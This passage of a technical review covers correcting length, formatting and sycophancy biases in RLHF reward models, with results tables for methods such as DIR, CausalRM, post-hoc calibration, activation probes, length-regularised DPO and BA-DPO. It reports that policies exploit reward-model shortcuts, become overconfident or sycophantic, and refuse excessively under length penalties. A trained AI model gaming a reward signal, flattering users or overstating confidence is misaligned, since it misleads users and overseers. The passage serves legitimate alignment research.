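A policy trained with DIR from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat that model in 54.3% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, and its answers averaged 679 tokens, down from 754. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 19.7%, compared with 10.6% to 13.2% for policies trained with four other reward models. The ArenaHard judge had instructions to value conciseness, so some of the policy's wins there may be due to its shorter answers.

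Li and colleagues tested formatting with training data that included a small number of false preferences for bold text and lists, similar to those Zhang and colleagues had used. The standard reward model chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. RewardBench accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the easiest category but rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in the other three. In this test, the model relied less on formatting without a general loss of sensitivity.

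The sycophancy results are less clear. In the hardest setting, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the training data, placing it on the preferred answer 70% of the time. They tested the reward models on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected answer. Accuracy was 79.7% with standard training, 84.0% with InfoRM and 86.2% with DIR. On unmodified pairs, accuracy was between 86.4% and 87.2% for all three.

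However, when the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers during training, DIR's accuracy was 90.3% on test pairs with the phrase in the rejected answer and 86.2% on unmodified pairs. Standard training gave 85.3% and 86.3%. DIR may therefore have taught the reward model to score answers slightly lower when they contain the phrase.

DIR increased the reward model's training time from 50 to 67 minutes. A trainer can handle more shortcuts by adding a classifier for each one, but has to label every pair for every shortcut.

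### CausalRM's split representation

CausalRM tries to avoid this labelling. Yang and colleagues, who presented it at the ICML 2026 conference, divide the representation $h$ into a causal code $z_c$ of 128 numbers and a non-causal code $z_n$ of 512. The reward is a linear function of $z_c$ alone. The loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}_c + \lambda_n\,\mathrm{KL}_n + \lambda_r\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 - \lambda_a L_{\text{adv}}$$

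The two KL terms limit the information in each code, as in InfoRM. $\hat{h}$ is a reconstruction of $h$ from both codes, and the reconstruction term keeps the model from discarding most of the representation. The last term, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is the Bradley-Terry loss of an adversary, a second head that learns to predict the preferred answer from $z_n$. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the rest of the model, so the rest of the model learns to make $z_n$ useless for predicting preferences.

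The adversary removes from $z_n$ whatever predicts the labels, which in most preference data includes length. The reconstruction term then encourages the model to keep that information in $z_c$, where it can affect the reward. Yang and colleagues present the adversary as enforcing invariance, but on this reading it mainly protects sensitivity, by keeping useful information out of $z_n$, which the reward can't use. The loss doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a causal attribute when both predict the label. Yang and colleagues give a theorem showing that the method can recover the causal factors, but it depends on further conditions about how the data vary.

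The experimental results are nevertheless favourable. The length experiment grouped the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and computed the standard deviation of the groups' average normalised rewards. The style experiment changed a dialogue dataset so that 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones opened with "Sure, here is the response:". It then tested the reward models on pairs in which each answer had a 30% chance of opening the same way. The table also includes ODIN and the MMD penalty, both of which had the relevant shortcut specified in advance.

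| Reward model | Accuracy on mathematics, familiar sources | Accuracy on mathematics, new sources | Spread of rewards across lengths | Accuracy on dialogue with stock openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | not given | 59.2% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 0.12 | 66.7% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 0.09 | 67.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 0.14 | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 0.03 | 70.6% |

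CausalRM had the smallest spread across lengths and the highest accuracy in each test. In the main length comparison, the competing models tended to penalise long solutions, so CausalRM improved on them mostly by removing a bias towards short ones. The spread is an average over different solutions, so it doesn't show how lengthening a given solution would change its score.

Yang and colleagues call the stock opening a sycophantic artefact, but it doesn't agree with or flatter the user, so the experiment is better understood as a test of style. Training on the altered data lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. Only about 21% of the test pairs had the opening on the rejected answer alone, where preferring the opening would lead a model to the wrong choice. A test made entirely of such pairs would probably show a larger accuracy gap between the models.

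The ablations don't settle why the method works. Without the adversary, the spread across lengths rose from 0.03 to 0.13 and accuracy on the stock-opening test fell by 3.3 points, so the adversary seems to help with shortcuts despite the argument above. Removing the KL limit on the non-causal code lowered accuracy on that test by 6.7 points, while removing the limit on the causal code lowered it by only 0.5. Removing both limits lowered accuracy by 24.6 points, to 46.0%.

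Yang and colleagues credit much of the gain over InfoRM to splitting the representation. In their ablation, the version without a split has the same scores as the InfoRM baseline in every column, so the two are probably the same model. That baseline used a KL coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's 0.001. In their tuning experiments, CausalRM's accuracy was already lower at 0.01. Some of the apparent benefit of the split may therefore come from CausalRM's weaker bottleneck.

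The policies trained with CausalRM improved as well. On mathematics problems from familiar sources, accuracy rose from 66.9% before reinforcement learning to 74.0%, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM, another method that changes the representation. Training the reward model took only slightly longer, 6.5 hours instead of 6.2.

Yang and colleagues also tested sensitivity by changing the final answer in mathematics solutions. CausalRM's scores shifted more, and more consistently, than the other reward models' scores. This is stronger evidence of sensitivity than benchmark accuracy, but the test covers only final answers in mathematics, where correctness is easy to define and alter.

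## Correcting length and style bias after the reward model is trained

Someone who cannot retrain a reward model can still correct its scores by subtracting an estimate of the bias from each one, or by changing the model's internal activations as it processes an answer. They can also leave the reward model unchanged and counter length bias while training the policy.

### Subtracting what length predicts

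The simplest correction takes a fixed amount off the score for every character. The right amount depends on the scale of the scores, which varies between reward models. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used eight reward models to rank language models and found that a penalty of 0.001 points per character usually helped, but made one reward model worse and had no effect on another. Their own method estimates the correction from the scores themselves. It treats each reward as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length $\ell$:

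$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\ell(x))$$

The estimate of $b$ at a given length is the average score of answers of similar length. The table shows this calculation for six answers, with lengths counted as similar if they are within 50 words of each other.

| Answer | Words | Score | Average score at similar lengths | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 120 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
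| C | 140 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| D | 400 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| E | 420 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| F | 440 | 1.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

Suppose B and D are responses to the same prompt. D originally scores 0.4 higher than B, but after the correction B scores 0.8 higher than D. The order within each group stays the same.

The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, so it treats the whole 1.2-point gap between the groups as bias. If 1.0 point of that gap came from better content, the correction should be only 0.2 points, and D should still win.

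The main version replaces the plain average with locally weighted regression. For each answer, it selects a set fraction of the other answers that are closest in length and fits a straight line to their scores. An answer at distance $d$ gets the weight $(1-(d/D)^3)^3$, where $D$ is the distance to the edge of the window, so the weight is 0.67 halfway to the edge and zero at the edge. The method then repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the line, which keeps a few unusual scores from distorting it. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred answers are enough for a useful fit.

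On RewardBench, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models. The average benchmark score rose by 2.9 points, and no model lost more than about one point. However, some of this gain may come from matching the benchmark's skew toward shorter answers. Huang and colleagues note that always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on the whole benchmark and 90% of the time on its Chat-Hard section. The best average score came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which would make a reward model prefer short answers.

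The same method works for any attribute that a program can count. Calibrating on the number of headers, lists and bold phrases raised the average by 1.9 points. Calibrating on length and formatting together raised it by 2.6 points, slightly less than calibrating on length alone did.

Calibrated rewards also improved policies. Huang and colleagues used FsfairX, the Llama 3 reward model from the autumn-leaves example, to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained policies on these pairs with DPO. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 62.8% to 69.5% for Gemma 2 9B, and shortened the models' answers by 22% and 24%, respectively. The fixed penalty produced most of the Gemma gain, raising the rate to 67.5%. When Shinoda and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemma, calibration raised the length-controlled win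 rate from 55.3% to 60.6% but lowered the raw win rate from 58.6% to 51.3%. The drop may reflect a bias toward longer answers in the raw rate, but the answers may also have lost some useful detail.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation instead of its output. To find how a model represents length, they took mathematics problems with both a concise and a verbose correct answer. They recorded the final-layer activations at the last token of each answer, a vector $h$, and subtracted the average vector for concise answers from the average for verbose ones. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction $p$, called a linear probe. The correction, which they call mechanistic reward shaping, removes the part of each activation that lies along $p$:

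$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward is a linear function of the activations, with weights $w$, the effect on the score is

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

Suppose $p \cdot h$ is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. If $w \cdot p$ is 0.5, the model rewards verbosity, and the correction lowers the two scores by 1.5 and 0.5. If $w \cdot p$ is −0.5, the model penalises verbosity, and the correction raises the scores by the same amounts. The user therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model rewards or penalises verbosity.

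Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using the pairs described earlier of a wrong answer and either a concise or a verbose correct one. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the correct answer, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
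| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Only DeBERTa, the oldest model, favoured longer answers. The other four did worse when the correct answer was verbose, with AllenAI's model dropping 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to curated training data meant to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have overcorrected. Some of the penalty may be fair, since the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the verbose versions could have introduced mistakes. But subtracting a length penalty, on the assumption that every reward model favours length, would have made these four worse on this test.

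The correction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models. The improvement for Skywork Llama was small and not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell to roughly chance. Its earlier 83.7% had come from a preference for length, and it could not tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar.

The size and even the sign of a length bias can depend on the prompts. Across RewardBench 2, the four newer models' scores correlated positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47. Removing the length direction raised these correlations slightly, whereas post-hoc calibration would have pushed them towards zero. Before choosing between the two methods, a user should measure the bias with edited answers to the kind of prompts the policy will receive.

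With the length correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest losses were about 2 points, for AllenAI's model and DeBERTa. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested both this method and post-hoc calibration under best-of-N, with mixed results that the next section describes.

### Biases that one direction does not capture

Fein and colleagues built probes for other biases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction almost eliminated this loss. However, the correction also weakened a reasonable preference for direct answers. Before it was applied, Skywork Llama always scored the direct answer above the hedged one on mathematics questions it ranked correctly, but afterwards it did so only 60% of the time. Another probe reduced position bias, a preference for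 options at certain positions in a list, though not in every model.

Sycophancy was harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced helpful agreement too, so the direction evidently carries useful information as well as bias. On mathematics, removing it cut the rate at which AllenAI's model accepted correct suggestions, on questions it had got wrong, from 96% to 28%, and raised the rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%.

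The reward models also gave higher scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations between score and typicality averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.37 for one pairing. Fein and colleagues argue that a single linear correction cannot remove this bias, but their own evidence is less clear. They trained a linear classifier to detect style from the activations and removed the direction it used. In four of the five models, a new classifier then did little better than guessing. That suggests a single direction holds much of the style signal, although removing it might still damage useful judgements.

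### Replacing the activations of individual neurons

The method that Shinoda and colleagues published in April 2026 changes individual neurons throughout the network. It targets the five attributes listed earlier: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 RewardBench examples, they measured how strongly each neuron's activation at the last token correlated with each attribute. They selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations and recorded each one's median activation.

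When the corrected model scores a new answer, it sets those neurons to their medians. If a neuron is usually at 0.9 for long answers and 0.1 for short ones, with a median of 0.4, it is now at 0.4 for both. The aim is to score answers as if they were equal in length and style, with the rest of the computation unchanged. A search on the same 500 examples determined how many neurons to replace, which was 1.7% in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2, but only 0.085% in FsfairX.

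To test the method, Shinoda and colleagues split the remaining RewardBench pairs by whether the preferred answer had more or less of each attribute. A bias towards an attribute raises accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer has more of it and lowers accuracy where it has less.

| Attribute | GRM, bias helps | GRM, bias hurts | FsfairX, bias helps | FsfairX, bias hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
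| Length | 89.9% → 90.2% | 89.3% → 89.4% | 95.1% → 95.3% | 77.9% → 78.0% |
| Paragraphs | 92.8% → 93.7% | 90.7% → 89.6% | 93.2% → 93.7% | 75.6% → 74.9% |
| Overlap | 92.2% → 91.6% | 89.9% → 90.3% | 79.5% → 79.5% | 82.5% → 83.3% |
| Exclamation marks | 94.3% → 94.3% | 85.6% → 85.6% | 90.8% → 91.5% | 71.1% → 72.2% |
| Bold text | 94.0% → 94.0% | 100% → 100% | 94.0% → 94.0% | 66.7% → 66.7% |

For paragraphs, both models got better where the bias helps and worse where it hurts, the opposite of the intended effect. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that corrections for different attributes may interfere with one another. In a later test with FsfairX, leaving the paragraph neurons out of the correction lowered a policy's length-controlled win rate from 39.5% to 38.2%. Replacing them may therefore still help, but the difference is small.

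The other changes are also small. A change of 0.1 points is only one or two pairs. FsfairX was 17.2 points less accurate when the preferred answer was shorter, both before and after the correction. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the usual trade-off between the two groups, but it does so mainly because it barely changes the scores. By contrast, post-hoc calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0% on the pairs where length bias hurts, and lowered it by 1.7 points on the others.

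The RM-Bench results show the same difference. Calibration is the correction, mentioned earlier, that reversed FsfairX's preference for rich style.

| Correction | GRM: Easy | GRM: Normal | GRM: Hard | FsfairX: Easy | FsfairX: Normal | FsfairX: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
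| Post-hoc calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Neuron replacement | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Calibration made GRM's three scores almost equal, as they should be for a model that ignores style, but it overcorrected FsfairX badly. Neuron replacement reduced GRM's gap between Easy and Hard by only 2.4 points and slightly widened FsfairX's. But it fixed the autumn-leaves example, where the correct answer now scores 0.0625 higher than the one with the invented hormone.

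Policies trained on pairs chosen with the corrected FsfairX had length-controlled win rates about 2 points higher, with answers of nearly the same length. The standard error of a win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can be as large as 1.8 points, so this is weak evidence. The effects may be small because many other neurons carry information about length, and later layers can still use it.

### Correcting length in the policy's objective

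With DPO, a length correction has to go into the policy's own loss. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted $\alpha$ points of reward for every token and derived the matching DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\right)$$

Here $m$ is the margin in the policy's implicit reward, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the token counts of the preferred and rejected answers. The added term attributes part of each label to length, so the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won. With $m = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradient weight is 0.27 when the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 when it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

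The human preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The length term brought answer lengths much closer to the starting model's, without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same KL strength $\beta$. A large $\beta$ can also keep ordinary DPO's answers short, but it limits every other improvement. At matched lengths, policies with the length term and a small $\beta$ won nearly 20% more often than ordinary DPO on dialogue and 15% more often on summarisation. In reinforcement learning, a trainer can also subtract a length penalty from the reward, which has side effects that the next section describes.

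Later methods changed how DPO calculates an answer's reward. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can gain a large reward from many small contributions. SamPO, introduced in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), samples the same number of tokens from both answers before comparing them. SimPO, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, uses log-probability per token instead of the total. These changes remove the length dependence in the formula, but not a preference for length in the labels. Length is also harder to control over repeated rounds of training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied a fixed length penalty and length-regularised DPO to several rounds of DPO and found that both reduced length only to a limited extent.

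Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, learn the size of the correction instead of fixing it in advance. The trainer names an attribute, and the loss adds a parameter $\theta$ to the margin when only the preferred answer has that attribute, or subtracts $\theta$ when only the rejected answer does. For length, an answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Training adjusts $\theta$ and the policy together. The same method works for formatting or any other attribute that a program can detect.

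The comparison of methods used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 people. The "gap" in the table is the policy's accuracy at predicting labels on pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on the other pairs.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
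| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. Length-regularised DPO removed more, and Ferrara and colleagues conclude from its negative gap that it reversed the bias, but a policy with no length preference can also have a negative gap. Suppose one answer is better by 1 point and labellers add 1 point to the longer answer. A policy that judges quality perfectly and ignores length predicts 73% of the labels on pairs of equal length. If the better answer is longer half the time, the policy predicts 88% of the labels in those cases and 50% in the others, or 69% overall. Its gap is then −0.04, the same as in the table. Length-regularised DPO may therefore have removed the preference without reversing it.

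The strength of the length term still needs careful tuning. At $\alpha = 0.02$, a previously published value, the term shortened the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown formatting from 58% in the starting model to 70%. Ferrara and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.005$ in their main comparison.

They also prove that preference labels can't determine the right correction. Adding $c$ to the reward of every long answer and subtracting $c$ from $\theta$ leaves all predicted labels the same but changes the policy. In these experiments, training started from the reference model with $\theta = 0$, which tends to preserve that model's habits. A trainer who wants a different result has to choose a target or collect judgements from people known to be unbiased.

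### Why correction does not add sensitivity

Some corrections estimate how much a reward model relies on a feature and subtract that reliance from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues describe these corrections as associational. Such corrections remove the part of the reward that varies with the feature in a particular set of answers, which may differ from the feature's causal effect.

Subtracting a function of length also leaves the margin between two answers of equal length unchanged. In the earlier Schrödinger's cat example, the correct explanation scored only 0.01 higher than an almost identical wrong one. No length correction can widen that margin much, because the two answers have nearly the same length. Methods that change activations can affect such pairs, but they only remove or replace signals, so they can't help if the model never detected the error. They help when the model has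 detected an error but a preference for style outweighs it.

RM-Bench's Normal split, where both answers have the same style, gives a rough test of this. The three corrections changed Normal accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, even when they changed Hard accuracy by 30 points. DeBERTa is the extreme case, since removing its length bias left it with almost no ability to judge the mathematics answers.

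Length-regularised DPO and BA-DPO train on preference labels, so the policy can still learn about quality from them. The length term only changes how much each pair contributes. If the labels rarely reflect factual errors, or a finished reward model has low Normal accuracy, the remedy is better preference data or a different reward model.

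## Checking that a shortcut is gone and not replaced by another

Much of the evidence for the fixes described so far comes from static sets of answers, such as the pairs in RewardBench and RM-Bench. But a policy trained on the corrected reward soon writes answers unlike those. If the reward model overvalues some other feature, the policy can exploit that feature instead of length. In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues named this problem "bias substitution" and worked out what evidence would rule it out.

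### Fixed answers and the policy's answers

Penalizing length can replace a length shortcut with one that favors overconfidence. For example, the policy can shorten "I'm not certain, but it was probably 1912" by dropping the hedge, and the length penalty rewards this. The reward model may also reward the answer for sounding more confident, since Fein and colleagues found that even high-quality reward models have biases involving overconfidence. The policy then gives shorter answers that sound surer than they should. A benchmark is unlikely to reveal this, because it tests every reward model on the same fixed answers.

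Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour. Responses that did were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. Lamparth and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the direction of the link between length and sycophancy reverses when human and model judges disagree, but the current paper no longer makes that claim.

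### Five possible outcomes

To classify a fix, one compares two policies that start from the same model. Policy $\pi$ is optimised against the original reward and $\pi'$ against the corrected one. The change in average true quality is

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

and the drift in an untargeted spurious feature $\phi_j$, such as stated confidence, is

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

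These two quantities determine the outcome:

| True quality | No untargeted feature drifts | At least one untargeted feature drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Real measurements are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes within about two standard errors. They also acknowledge that averages can hide changes. For example, average confidence may stay the same if a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

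The definitions count drift in either direction, so a length fix that also reduced flattery would be a success with side effects, even though few trainers would object to less flattery. The sign of each drift is therefore worth reporting along with the label.

### Why scores on fixed answers cannot separate these outcomes

According to the first theorem, no score computed from fixed answers can always distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. One example in which all four outcomes have identical test results is enough to prove this.

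Suppose every answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The reward model adds up all three, and the fix removes length from the sum. The four cases differ only in the starting policy. They share the same reward model, fix and test answers, so their test scores are identical.

If these attributes follow a normal distribution among the starting policy's answers, with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, optimisation moves their averages to

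$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi] = \frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}$$

where $w$ lists the reward's weights. The fix changes the weights on length, confidence and quality from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(0, 1, 1)$. With $\beta = 1$, average confidence therefore changes by minus its correlation with length, and so does average quality.

| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
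|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Policy D's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had also favored quality, and the fix removed that benefit. Average length falls by 1 in every row, so checking that the policy's answers got shorter doesn't distinguish the outcomes either.

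The published proof assumes that length is positively correlated with confidence, the other spurious feature. The fix therefore makes confidence less common, which the definitions still count as substitution. The table uses a negative correlation instead, so the policy relies more on confidence, and the proof still works. In both versions, quality falls only because it is correlated with length, and it would fall just as far if confidence stayed the same. A case can therefore meet the definition of harmful substitution even if the new shortcut didn't cause the harm.

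The theorem describes only what can happen, so benchmarks may still be useful in typical cases. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policies' results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A benchmark can evidently help to shortlist reward models, though it can't certify that a shortcut is gone.

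The proof also depends on test answers that don't come from the starting policy. If the answers do come from the starting policy, a trainer can estimate the outcome without training anything, by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised for each prompt. This works only for weak optimisation. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\beta$, the weighted sample is as informative as an unweighted sample 37% of its size. At $3\beta$, the figure is about 0.01%, because a few answers carry nearly all the weight.

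### Changes in scale and in the data used to fit the fix

Ranking accuracy also does not reflect changes in the size of the scores, which matter in reinforcement learning. Removing a feature usually changes how widely the scores vary, and can increase the variation. In one constructed example from Lamparth and colleagues, removing length raised the root-mean-square score from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had been partly cancelling the other features. This increase affects policy training much like lowering $\beta$ by about a fifth.

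The outcome can also depend on which answers are used to estimate the correction. Suppose the reward falls with length for short answers and rises with length for long ones. A correction fitted to short answers then rewards length, while one fitted to longer answers penalizes it. In a simulation of this kind, Lamparth and colleagues kept the starting policy and the reward the same and changed only the average length of the fitting data. True quality rose by 0.14 with one dataset and fell by 0.10 with the other.

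### What measurements on the policy's answers can establish

By the second theorem, the outcome can be identified from the answers of the two optimised policies. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes depend only on $\Delta J$ and the drifts, which are averages over those answers. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows which measurements are enough. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, for example, test policies and give some indication of quality, but they aren't enough because they don't report drift in untargeted features.

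The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that the evaluator can measure true quality and that they have a complete list of spurious features. With a partial list, the evaluator can conclude at most that no substitution occurred among the listed features. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

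To produce substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They ran 600 training steps with each of three values of $\lambda$ and four random seeds.

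They then gave the policies 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and asked for an answer to each, along with the probability that it was correct. Another language model graded the answers. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a sycophancy test in which the user challenges a correct answer.

| | Starting model | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
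| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The stronger penalty made the policy less accurate and more confident. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty evidently caused both. MMLU accuracy held steady, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length.

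Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues expected the reward model to favour confident answers, but they didn't test this on the policy's answers or measure refusals. The four runs also differed considerably, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ was 0.29 to 0.52.

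The penalty was also stronger than correcting the length bias required. Unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because of a 256-token limit. The weaker penalty already brought answers slightly below the starting model's length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of significance. The stronger penalty, which did the clear damage, cut answers to 22 tokens below the starting model's length. The experiment therefore shows that pushing a policy towards shorter answers can do harm that measuring length does not reveal, but it is weaker evidence that a fix that only cancels an existing bias would do such harm.

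TriviaQA is also a narrow measure of true quality. Accuracy stayed at 0.56 in training without the penalty, so the penalty had no lost accuracy to recover. The training prompts were general requests from UltraFeedback, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would rate the shorter answers to them as better or worse.

Other setups provide some support. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Miao and colleagues, who developed InfoRM, applied a fixed length penalty to three policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

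Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, they tested 17 attributes in rewrites of unchanged length and found 10 that the reward model scored higher but a language model judge rated worse. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A policy under a length penalty could still exploit these biases, although the audit doesn't show that policies learn to.

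### Calibration and probes under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the two length corrections from the previous section, post-hoc calibration and removing a length direction from the activations. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest, before and after correction.

On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average strength of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rate of answers chosen after each correction over those chosen before it.

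| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
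| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On school mathematics problems, the four newer models had almost no length preference within prompts before calibration, with an average correlation strength of 0.02. Calibration gave them a preference for longer answers, with an average of 0.12. After calibration, AllenAI's model chose a correct solution 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%. The accuracy of the other four models changed by less than one percentage point.

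The problem is partly the choice of statistic. The 64 candidates came from an unoptimised policy, so anyone could have seen the overcorrection by computing the within-prompt correlation on fixed answers. This check takes much less compute than training a policy and catches one common mistake.

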